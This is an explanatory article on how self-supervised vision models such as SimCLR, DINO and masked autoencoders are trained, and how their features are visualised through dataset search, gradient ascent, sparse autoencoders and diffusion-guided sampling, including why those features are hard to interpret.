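# Feature visualisation in self-supervised vision models, and why their features are hard to interpret

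## Self-supervised vision models and what it means to interpret a feature

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into lists of numbers, layer by layer. Each number measures how strongly some part of the network responds to the image. Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what causes those responses. Researchers choose one number, or a combination of several, and look for the images that make it largest. They either search a large collection of photographs or synthesise a new image by adjusting its pixels step by step (activation maximisation).

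Many of the best-known results in feature visualisation come from networks trained to name the object in a photograph. Self-supervised models learn from images without human labels or captions. Some evidence suggests that people find their features harder to interpret, but the evidence is mixed. It is also hard to judge without knowing what the models were trained to do, since a feature usually exists because it helped with a training task.

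### Training with labels

A supervised model learns from images that people have labelled. The usual source is ImageNet, whose standard training set holds about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's last layer has one unit for each class, and each unit gives the photograph a score. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. For a photograph of a goldfish, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.11 as the probability on "goldfish" rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Training repeatedly computes how each weight in the network affects the loss and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, over many passes through the photographs.

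Nobody specifies what the layers between a classifier's input and output should respond to. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) showed that features in one classifier, GoogLeNet, build up over successive layers from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. The labels shape these inner features only indirectly. For example, training keeps a unit that responds to fur because fur helps to tell dogs from buses.

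### Training without labels

Self-supervised training keeps most of this machinery but replaces the human label with something a program can compute from the image. The main designs fall roughly into four families: pretext tasks, contrastive learning, self-distillation and masked reconstruction. This grouping is for convenience; *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) groups them differently and treats the early pretext tasks as precursors of the modern methods.

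A pretext task is one that researchers use only for what a network learns by solving it. In *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) gave a network the lightness of each pixel and trained it to predict the colour, as a choice among 313 colour bins. Any colour photograph provides the right answers. They used bins because an apple may be red, green or yellow, and a network trained to minimise its distance from the true colour learns to predict a greyish average. Predicting colour well requires some information about what the picture contains, since grass tends to be green and ladybirds red.

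In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) divided a square of the image into a three-by-three grid, took a tile from each cell and shuffled the nine tiles. They trained a network to identify which shuffle, from a fixed list, they had used. A network can match tiles by lines that run across the cut, or by the faint colour fringes that a camera lens leaves, without learning anything about objects. To prevent these shortcuts, they left random gaps between the tiles, 11 pixels on average, and jittered the colour channels. Shortcuts also matter for interpretation, because a task may favour features for properties that no person would count as the content of the picture.

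Contrastive learning starts from two altered copies, or views, of the same photograph. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the alterations are random cropping, colour distortion and blur. The network has to give the two views similar outputs and keep them apart from the views of every other photograph in the batch. For views $i$ and $j$ of one photograph, with outputs $z_i$ and $z_j$, the loss is

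$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two output vectors, $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near misses from far ones, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. This is the classifier's loss with the other view of the same photograph as the correct class. A batch of 8,192 photographs gives each view 16,382 wrong answers. Colour distortion matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because crops of one photograph share a colour distribution, so without the distortion a network could match them by colour alone.

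SimCLR also splits the model into two parts, as most later methods do. The backbone, a convolutional network (ResNet-50), turns the image into 2,048 numbers. A small network on top of it, the projector, reduces these to 128, and the loss applies only to the projector's output. After training, researchers discard the projector. They usually test the backbone with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the outputs of the frozen model. Linear probes do more than 10% better on the layer before the projector than on the layer after it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the projector discarding whatever the random alterations change. In one check, they rotated images during pretraining and then trained small classifiers to recover the rotation. These classifiers were 67.6% accurate on the backbone's output and 25.6% accurate on the projector's, where guessing gives 25%. Visualising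 features in the projector may therefore give quite a different picture of the model from visualising features in the backbone.

*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, which uses nearly the same loss but takes its wrong answers from a queue of recent outputs that can be much longer than a batch. A second copy of the network computes these outputs. At each step, its weights keep 99.9% of their old value and take the rest from the first copy, so they change slowly and old and new entries in the queue stay comparable.

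Self-distillation does without the wrong answers. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, in which a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" with the same architecture. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops of the photograph, while the student also receives several small ones, so it must predict from a fragment what the teacher outputs for most of the scene. Both outputs are probability distributions over a long list of entries, and the loss is again a cross-entropy. The two networks could match trivially by giving the same output for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's scores, which stops any one entry from dominating, and by sharpening the resulting distribution, which stops it from becoming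 flat.

DINO works especially well with vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and represents each one as a vector, called a patch token. Every layer updates each token using information from the others. In the common ViT-B/16 design, a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, plus a class token that gathers information from the whole image. DINOv2 added a prediction task on masked patches and used much more data. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the method to 7 billion parameters, with changes meant to keep the patch tokens informative, and then compressed the resulting model into smaller ones.

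Masked reconstruction is the simplest of the four to describe. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid a random 75% of the patches, ran the backbone on the rest, and trained a small decoder to fill in the missing pixels. The loss is the squared pixel error on the hidden patches, and the decoder, like SimCLR's projector, is discarded after training. Most of the patches have to be hidden because neighbouring patches are so similar. If only a few were hidden, the network could fill them in by extending nearby lines and textures, without recognising any object.

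These families are unlikely to produce the same features. In *Understanding contrastive versus reconstructive self-supervised learning of Vision Transformers*, Morcos, Bordes and colleagues (2022) compared the internal representations of contrastive and reconstructive models and found them markedly dissimilar, with differences starting in early layers. A result about DINOv2 may apply to other self-distillation models, but it may not hold for a masked autoencoder.

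### Models that learn from captions

CLIP and SigLIP are useful comparisons for the DINO models and often appear next to them, but they are not self-supervised in the sense of learning from images alone. They need no class labels, but they learn from text paired with images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision (2021)* describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder process a batch of pairs, and training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of all mismatched ones. SigLIP, from *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training (2023)*, instead classifies each image-text combination in the batch separately as a match or a mismatch. What people write in captions therefore shapes the features of both models.

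Researchers use inconsistent terms for these training methods. The CLIP paper lists four earlier methods that learned from text and images together, which their inventors had called unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. The training methods also increasingly overlap. SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds two self-supervised objectives, self-distillation and masked prediction, for the last 20% of its training. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), whose human study is central to the question of interpretability, groups CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 together as "foundation models". If that group differs from label-trained models, a lack of human language in training may not be the reason, because CLIP and SigLIP were trained on large amounts of text.

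The two kinds of model may differ internally. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* reports that CLIP favours a summary of the whole image, while DINOv2 preserves the local detail that lets us link a response to a particular patch.

### What there is to visualise

In a convolutional network, a layer slides the same small filter over every position of its input. The filter's responses across all positions form a channel, which maps where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. A visualisation can target a single neuron, meaning one channel at one position, or the whole channel. *Feature Visualization*, a standard reference on the method published in the online journal Distill, describes both options, as well as targeting a complete layer or one of the classifier's output classes.

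A vision transformer has no filters of that kind after its first step, but the coordinates of its patch tokens are a close analogue. For example, coordinate 300 of the 768 in a patch token has a value at each of the 196 patches, so it also gives a map over the image. The transformer's layers also contain neurons, inside the small networks that process each token. A "unit" is any single coordinate of a layer's activations, whether a channel, a neuron or a token coordinate.

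The interesting quantities in a layer need not correspond to single units. They may correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of units. The activation of a direction on a patch with activation vector $e$ is the dot product $v \cdot e$, where $v$ holds the weights. A unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Activation maximisation works just as well on a direction as on a unit, but a layer with 768 units has infinitely many directions, so someone has to choose which to examine.

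A classifier's output units correspond to named classes, so anyone can check whether an image synthesised for the goldfish unit looks like a goldfish. This tests the visualisation method as much as the model. The classifier's inner units have no names, but a researcher can trace which class scores they raise or lower. In a self-supervised model, even the outputs have no predefined meaning. Training alone determines what SimCLR's 128 outputs and the entries in DINO's output distribution represent, and DINO's class token, despite its traditional name, is never matched to a label. A linear probe can supply class names after training, and Colin and colleagues use one to find which features matter for recognising ImageNet classes. But a feature that matters for the model's own task and not for any ImageNet class would get a low score and could easily go unexamined.

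### Units that respond to several things

A unit may respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, even when each concept has a name. Such units are called polysemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a vision neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no known property in common.

One proposed cause is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active at once, the overlaps cause little interference.

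A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $e$ into a much longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and the decoder rebuilds $e$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one dictionary feature, a direction in the original layer. Training reduces the difference between $e$ and $\hat{e}$ while keeping $z$ sparse.

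A layer with two units and three features is enough to show the mechanism. In this example, "cat" has the direction (0.8, 0.6), "car" has (0.8, −0.6) and "water" has (−1, 0). The offsets are zero, and the encoder scores each feature by its dot product with the activations and keeps only the highest score.

| Patch contains | Unit 1, unit 2 | Cat score | Car score | Water score | Rebuilt activations |
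|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, strength 2 | 1.6, 1.2 | **2.0** | 0.56 | −1.6 | 1.6, 1.2 |
| Car, strength 2 | 1.6, −1.2 | 0.56 | **2.0** | −1.6 | 1.6, −1.2 |
| Water, strength 2 | −2, 0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | **2.0** | −2, 0 |

Unit 1's activation is 1.6 for both the cat and the car, so its top-activating images would be a mixture of the two. The dictionary separates them and rebuilds their activations exactly. If a cat and a car appear in the same patch, their activations add up to (3.2, 0), and both features score 2.56. Keeping only one entry loses an object, while keeping two recovers both objects but rebuilds the activations as (4.1, 0) instead of (3.2, 0), because each direction picks up part of the other's signal. The method relies on sparsity, so it works less well on crowded patches.

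Real dictionaries are much larger. Colin and colleagues trained theirs on every patch token from about 1.28 million ImageNet images, or about 250 million vectors for a model that divides each image into 196 patches. For the models with 768 coordinates, they learned 7,680 dictionary features and allowed 38 to be active for each patch.

The labels "cat" and "car" in the example came from outside the dictionary. A real dictionary feature has only an index, so someone has to look at images to find out what it responds to. Training and the usual checks aim for a dictionary that is large, sparse and nearly orthogonal, but Chiaburu and colleagues point out that these properties don't guarantee that its entries match anything a person would recognise as a concept. Much of the literature calls dictionary features "monosemantic", but this is a hope that needs testing each time.

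Units can also be polysemantic without any crowding. Suppose a layer has two units and only two features, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, but unit 1 still responds to both. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* is named after this distinction. The features in such a layer are cleanly separated but don't line up with the unit axes, so a polysemantic unit is weak evidence about the representation as a whole.

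### What "hard to interpret" can mean

People may call a feature hard to interpret because its synthetic image is unrecognisable. This is partly due to how the image is synthesised. The space of possible images is so large that many of them activate a feature strongly without resembling anything, and how natural the result looks depends on the constraints the researcher imposes.

A feature may also be called hard to interpret because its top-activating images share nothing obvious. It may be polysemantic, or it may respond to something consistent that people tend to overlook, such as a kind of blur or a position in the frame. The top nine images are only 0.0007% of a collection of 1.28 million, and they reveal little about the images that activate the feature moderately.

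A stricter standard is whether people who have studied a feature can predict its response to an image they have not seen before. Colin and colleagues show participants a synthetic image, nine top-activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature fires in each. The participants then either click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to fire, or describe in words what it represents. The two tasks can give different results, since a feature may be easy to locate but hard to put into words.

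A feature can be interpretable by one standard but not by another. Suppose that a feature's nine top-activating photographs all show a dog on a lawn. The theme looks obvious, but if the feature responds to grass, anyone who took it for a dog detector will wrongly predict that it activates on a photograph of a dog on a sofa. Conversely, a feature whose synthetic image is impossible to interpret may have photographs that make its meaning clear.

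The evidence on self-supervised models is of three kinds. Studies of the reliability of synthetic images address whether those images are recognisable. Counts of units that match a labelled object or texture come closest to testing whether a unit's top-activating images have something in common, though they include only concepts on the list of labels. Experiments in which people choose between new images or click on them test whether people can predict a unit's response, and these give the most direct support for claims about human understanding.

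## How maximally activating images are found

### Searching a collection of photographs

The simplest way to find what activates a feature is to run a large collection of photographs through the model, record the feature's activation on each, and keep the photographs with the highest activations. This procedure, called dataset search, needs only the trained model and images, so it works the same way for self-supervised models and classifiers.

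A unit in a convolutional network or a vision transformer has a separate activation at each position in an image, so researchers must combine these activations into one number before ranking the photographs. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on one of 196 patches in photograph A and zero on the rest, but 1 on every patch in photograph B. Photograph A ranks higher by the maximum (10 against 1), but B ranks higher by the mean (1 against 0.05). The maximum therefore tends to favour small objects, and the mean textures and backgrounds. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.3 times the maximum to 0.7 times the mean, counting negative activations as zero in the mean.

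The map also shows where to crop. *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from layer 5 of a label-trained vision transformer. One feature's top-activating photograph shows a lizard on a pebbly road, but the activation is high on the pebbles and low on the lizard. Without the map, a viewer might take the feature for a lizard detector. Cropping helps less in the model's last layer, where every token has much the same information and the map is fairly uniform.

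Researchers also have to choose how many photographs to show. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to describe neurons in words, shows four for each neuron, while Colin and colleagues showed their participants nine. Even a few can suggest differences between training methods. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) shows the top-activating images of five neurons after each of layers 0, 6 and 11 in DINOv2, CLIP and a masked autoencoder. DINOv2's neurons already respond most strongly to complex images in the middle layer, while some of the masked autoencoder's respond most strongly to simple textures even in the last one. This fits the earlier finding that these families differ internally, though so few neurons can only illustrate the difference.

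The main weakness of dataset search is that things occur together in photographs, like the dog and the lawn in the earlier example. *Feature Visualization* gives this as the main reason for synthesising images instead, since optimisation favours adding a dog only if the dog raises the activation. The dataset may also contain few examples of what the feature responds to most.

Zhou and colleagues needed 4,252 seconds on one high-end GPU to scan ImageNet for a feature, compared with 48 seconds to synthesise an image by gradient ascent. But a single scan can record the activations of every feature in a layer, so the scanning time per feature is much lower when a study covers thousands of them.

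### Synthesising an image by gradient ascent

Activation maximisation treats the image as the thing to train. The network's weights stay fixed, and the program adjusts the pixels. If $s(x)$ is the chosen feature's activation on image $x$, the aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x s(x)$$

The program starts from random noise. The same backpropagation that computes weight updates during training can compute how a small change to each pixel would affect $s$. The program then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, a step that *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes as

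$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. It repeats this for a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

Without limits on the image, the search can increase a unit's activation indefinitely. In the first layer, a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, $w \cdot x$, plus a constant, so the gradient is $w$ for every image. Each step adds more of $w$, which raises the contrast and the activation. If the program rescales the image to a fixed norm after each step, the image converges to a scaled copy of $w$, the unit's filter. In deeper layers, the gradient changes with the image, so different starting points may lead to different results.

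*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method with this kind of rescaling and applied it to two kinds of network trained without labels. One was a deep belief network, which learns a statistical model of its inputs one layer at a time. The other was a stack of denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore randomly corrupted images, much as a masked autoencoder restores hidden patches. Labels were used only to choose some of the training settings for the digit images.

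On handwritten digits, some third-layer units gave shapes like distorted digits. On patches of natural images 12 pixels wide, Erhan and colleagues found gratings in the second layer of the belief network and corner detectors in the second and third layers of the autoencoder. They started the search for each unit from nine different random images, and most starts led to roughly the same picture. This was no longer true with patches 20 pixels wide. They suspected the method worked on the smaller patches only because those images were simple.

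Later work used much larger images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained an autoencoder with a billion parameters on 200-by-200-pixel frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They then measured how well each neuron separated faces from other pictures in a test set of 37,000 images. The best neuron was 81.7% accurate, compared with 74% for the best of 100,000 random linear filters and 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. They also found that the network was sensitive to cat faces and human bodies.

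Le and colleagues visualised the face neuron by both methods. Its 48 top-activating test images were faces, but more than a third of the test images were faces, so there were many to find. The image synthesised by optimisation, which did not depend on the test set, also looked like a face. When they removed every training frame in which a standard detector found a face, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, no better than the linear filters. These experiments show that a network can develop a recognisable face unit without labels, but they show little about how typical such units are, because Le and colleagues used labels to search for the best one.

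### Why unconstrained ascent gives noise

With modern networks, plain gradient ascent usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the feature very strongly. These patterns are high-frequency, meaning that brightness or colour changes sharply between neighbouring pixels. *Feature Visualization* describes the result as an optical illusion for neural networks.

One reason is the size of the search space. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. If every value moves slightly in the direction of its gradient, the combined effect on the activation can be large even when no single change is visible. Adversarial examples, which are images altered faintly to make a model misclassify them, rely on the same sensitivity.

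The network's architecture can also add patterns to the image. Many convolutional layers move their filters by more than one pixel at a time. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once. If its weights are equal and each position counts equally towards the activation, the gradient along a row of pixels is 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. Each ascent step adds a little of this alternation to the image. *Feature Visualization* considers such checkerboards in the gradient an important part of the explanation for these patterns, but not all of it.

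### Penalties and random changes

Most remedies make fine patterns either costly or useless. The total-variation penalty makes them costly. It measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, for instance as

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

and the program maximises $s(x) - \lambda\,TV(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A row of five pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 4, while a row with one clean edge, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore discourages noise more than edges, but it still discourages edges. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect and the same drawback.

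Jitter shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step, which stops fine patterns from reliably raising the activation. A one-pixel shift inverts a fine checkerboard, so a checkerboard that raises the activation at one step may lower it at the next, and the changes tend to cancel out. The outline of a dog barely changes under the same shift. Small random rotations and changes of scale work in the same way.

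Ghiasi and colleagues add two further kinds of random change. Their colour shift multiplies the whole image by a random factor and adds a random amount to each colour channel:

$$CS(x) = \sigma x + \mu, \qquad \mu \sim U(-1, 1), \quad \sigma \sim e^{U(-1,1)}$$

The factor $\sigma$ lies between about 0.37 and 2.72, so the pattern has to activate the feature at many levels of contrast and under many tints. They also add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel, which hides faint patterns that depend on exact pixel values. They call this Gaussian smoothing because averaging over the noise smooths the objective, although it doesn't blur the image. The noise's standard deviation falls steadily from 0.5 at the start to zero at the end, so fine detail can form late in the process.

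Using these changes presupposes that the feature still responds after they are applied. A unit that responds only to a particular shade of green will respond poorly under large colour shifts, so its synthetic image may be misleading or faint. The same could happen to a self-supervised feature for exact position or fine texture, so it is worth trying several sets of changes before calling a feature uninterpretable.

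### Building the image from waves

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. *Feature Visualization* adjusts this description instead of the pixels. If $z$ holds the wave coefficients and $w$ gives more weight to the slow, broad waves, the image is

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$$

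where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The weighting excludes no images, but a step of a given size now changes broad shapes more than fine detail. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, and so do the red, green and blue values of a pixel. The method compensates for both correlations.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that making random changes to the image during synthesis stops working on recent architectures, however many changes they add. They synthesised images for all 1,000 output classes of a vision transformer and compared the average strength of each frequency with that in ImageNet photographs. The synthetic images had far more energy in the high frequencies. They did not see this excess in older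 networks such as VGG.

Their remedy, MACO, is to fix the magnitudes. They write each coefficient as $re^{i\varphi}$, where $r$ is the magnitude and $\varphi$ the phase. They set $r$ to the average magnitude in a collection of photographs and optimise only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[s\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

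Here $\tau$ is a random change to the image, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The optimiser can move the waves but can't strengthen them, so it can't fill the image with high-frequency noise. It can still produce recognisable objects, because people recognise objects mainly from phase. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need for a penalty.

The three recipes compare as follows.

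| Recipe | What the steps adjust | Random changes at each step | Penalty | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | Wave coefficients, with colours decorrelated | Jitter up to 16 pixels and again up to 8, scaling up to 5%, rotation up to 5° | None | 2,560 |
| Ghiasi and colleagues | Pixels | Jitter up to 32 pixels, colour shift, Gaussian noise | Total variation, $\lambda$ = 0.00005 | 400 |
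| Fel and colleagues (MACO) | Phases only | Crops averaging 25% of the image, uniform noise up to 0.1 | None | 256 |

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on supervised classifiers with 174 online participants. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph with a different part hidden in each, and judged which copy would activate a given output unit more. People who had seen MACO images for the unit did significantly better than people who had seen images from the older Fourier method. Those who had seen the older images did not do significantly better than people who had seen no images. Units in the vision transformer were harder to predict than units in the two convolutional networks. The test covered only output units, which stand for named classes, so it doesn't show how well MACO works on the inner features of a self-supervised model.

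Making the images more natural also lowers the activation they reach. In one classifier, the full method reached a class score of 5.12. Removing the random crops, the noise and the mask that hides unimportant regions raised the score to 11.7 but made the images less like photographs. Fixing the magnitudes also restricts the images. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualisation may sometimes need to depart from the spectrum of natural images, for example to reveal that a model relies on a spurious pattern.

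*VITAL* (2025) uses photographs more directly, optimising an image so that its feature distributions in the network match those of 50 real reference images, with jitter at each step. The method is between free synthesis and dataset search, since the result depends on the reference images as well as the feature.

### Vision transformers, and which layer to visualise

The recipe by Ghiasi and colleagues was designed for vision transformers. Their target is coordinate $i$ of layer $l$, summed over all patches $p$. With eight randomly altered copies $a_k(x)$ of the image at each step, the full problem is

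$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_{k=1}^{8}\left[\sum_p \left(f_{l,i}(a_k(x))\right)_p - \lambda\,TV(a_k(x))\right]$$

The total-variation term is a penalty, so its sign has to be negative, although the paper prints a plus sign. The optimisation uses Adam with a learning rate that falls from 0.1 to zero, and each image takes at most 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

Results depend heavily on which part of the transformer the method targets. Each transformer block consists mainly of an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first takes in. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. In ViT-B/16, it expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies the nonlinear function GELU to each, and compresses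 them back to 768.

When Ghiasi and colleagues maximised coordinates of the keys, queries and values, they mostly got high-frequency patterns like those from unconstrained ascent. Some early-layer images were roughly interpretable, but the deeper layers were worse. The same method gave recognisable images for the 3,072 activations after the GELU. These images progressed from edges to whole objects over successive layers, as in GoogLeNet.

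They suggest that the narrow layers pack too many features into 768 coordinates, so each coordinate responds to a mixture, while the wider layer has room to separate them. This is the superposition hypothesis applied to one part of the network. Their experiment doesn't isolate width as the cause, because the wide layer also applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which may encourage features to line up with the coordinates. Either way, a study that visualises only keys or patch-token coordinates could make a transformer look much less interpretable than one that visualises its feed-forward neurons.

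Ghiasi and colleagues tested the recipe on 38 transformers, from families including DeiT, Swin and ConViT. The checkpoints in their appendix are all classifiers trained with labels, not self-supervised models, and the CLIP models they also examined learned from captions. The recipe doesn't use labels, so it should run on DINO or a masked autoencoder without changes, but the study doesn't show how recognisable the results would be.

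### Choosing a target without class outputs

In a classifier, the class scores are obvious targets, but a self-supervised model has at least four kinds of target to choose from.

The first is a unit, in any layer, with the same objective as for a classifier's inner units.

The same method works almost as easily for a dictionary feature from a sparse autoencoder. The program runs the image through the model, passes the layer's activations to the autoencoder's encoder, and maximises one entry of the encoder's output. The encoder applies a function that sets most entries to zero. If the starting image of random noise leaves the chosen entry at zero, its gradient may be zero too, and the ascent can't begin. Maximising the entry's score before that function is applied avoids the problem. Another option is to maximise the match between the activations and the feature's decoder direction, which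 can give a somewhat different image.

In the DINO family, a third kind of target is an entry in the model's output distribution, known as a prototype. Like SimCLR's outputs, prototypes come from a small network on top of the backbone. Maximising a prototype's score before the softmax probably works better than maximising its probability afterwards. *Feature Visualization* found that class scores gave better images than class probabilities, perhaps because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the alternatives. A prototype's probability can be raised in the same way. One disadvantage of prototypes as targets is that several may give almost the same image, since *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* (2024) identifies redundancy among them. Another is that people who use these models usually keep only the backbone, as *Generalization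 of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Protein Localization Across Microscopy Domains* (2026) does, and so have no prototypes to visualise.

The target can also be another image. The program can maximise the cosine similarity between the model's embeddings of $x$ and a chosen photograph, where an embedding is the model's output vector for a whole image.

The blog post *playing with vision embeddings* optimises an image to match a photograph's DINOv3 embedding. At each step, it applies random crops and alterations like those used to train the model. DINOv3 learned to give such views similar embeddings, so the crops and alterations discourage noise but preserve the content that the embedding captures. The post also uses a total-variation penalty and generates the pixels with an untrained transformer, which makes the images look cleaner. An embedding combines many features, so the result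 is closer to a reconstruction of the photograph than to a picture of any one feature.

### Generators and diffusion models

The remedies so far rely on simple rules about what photographs look like. Another approach uses a generator, a network $G$ that has learned to turn a list of numbers $u$ into a realistic image. The program maximises $s(G(u))$ by adjusting $u$ instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image that the generator can produce. *Feature Visualization* notes that such methods give the most photorealistic results, but that it may be unclear which parts of an image come from the feature and which from the generator. For example, a generator that has learned to produce only complete dogs will produce a complete dog for a feature that responds to floppy ears.

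Diffusion models are now a common choice of generator. They start from random noise and remove it gradually, using a network that estimates the clean image at each step. Some methods control them through text. DiffExplainer learns a few artificial words for a text-to-image model's prompt so that the resulting images activate the target. DEXTER searches for real words instead. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on DINOv3, DEXTER's best image for one dictionary feature reached an activation of only 1.4, where other methods reached about 15. They argue that a prompt can't express many visual features, which is a particular concern for models trained without text.

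Their own method, EnergyDPS, has no prompt. It starts from the question of what a good set of explanatory images would be. The images should activate the feature strongly on average, and they should otherwise be as much like ordinary photographs as possible. Zhou and colleagues measure the departure from ordinary photographs by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of natural images, the distribution that reaches a required average activation with the smallest departure is

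$$q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp(\beta\,s(x))$$

where a higher requirement means a larger $\beta$. For example, take two equally common photographs with activations of 2 and 5. With $\beta = 1$, the second becomes about 20 times as likely as the first, since $e^3 \approx 20$, but the first remains possible. Dataset search with a cut-off at 4 would exclude it entirely. In the other direction, raising $\beta$ without limit concentrates the probability on the most activating images, as activation maximisation does. Zhou and colleagues also show that a penalty such as total variation amounts to a crude version of $p(x)$, because the image that maximises $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the most probable one under a distribution proportional to $\exp(s(x) - \lambda R(x))$.

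EnergyDPS draws images from $q_\beta$ by modifying the steps of an ordinary diffusion model. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the clean image. EnergyDPS feeds this estimate to DINOv3, computes how to change the current noisy image to raise the feature's activation, and moves the image slightly in that direction. The diffusion model then continues from the altered image. Generating an image takes 96 seconds, twice as long as gradient ascent on pixels but less than half as long as DiffExplainer.

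Sampling images at several levels of activation can show more about a feature than looking only at the strongest examples. For one DINOv3 feature, weakly activating images showed green surfaces with lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. Images with higher activation showed a tennis ball against more varied backgrounds. Someone who saw only the strongest images would have described the feature as a ball detector and missed its response to courts.

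Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 100 dictionary features from a convolutional version of DINOv3. Four people rated sets of four images from 1 (no visible common concept) to 4 (a very clear one), without knowing which method had produced them. EnergyDPS averaged about 2.9, while DiffExplainer and a method labelled MACO each averaged about 2. All four people gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but the margins varied widely. One person's averages were 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for "MACO", while another's were 3.57 and 1.02. The comparison is also weak evidence about MACO as Fel and colleagues designed it, because Zhou and colleagues describe their version as optimising pixels directly and don't mention the fixed magnitudes that define the original.

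The diffusion model still influences the result. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a model trained on ImageNet with one trained only on faces, an automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They acknowledge that a model trained on natural images may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the feature responds to. The ratings don't measure this bias, because images can share a clear concept that came partly from the diffusion model.

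EnergyDPS was also used to compare 100 randomly chosen neurons with 100 dictionary features in the same DINOv3 model. GPT-5.4 rated four images for each neuron and feature on the same scale.

| Target | Mean rating (1 to 4) | Share rated above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| Dictionary features | 2.90 | 74% |

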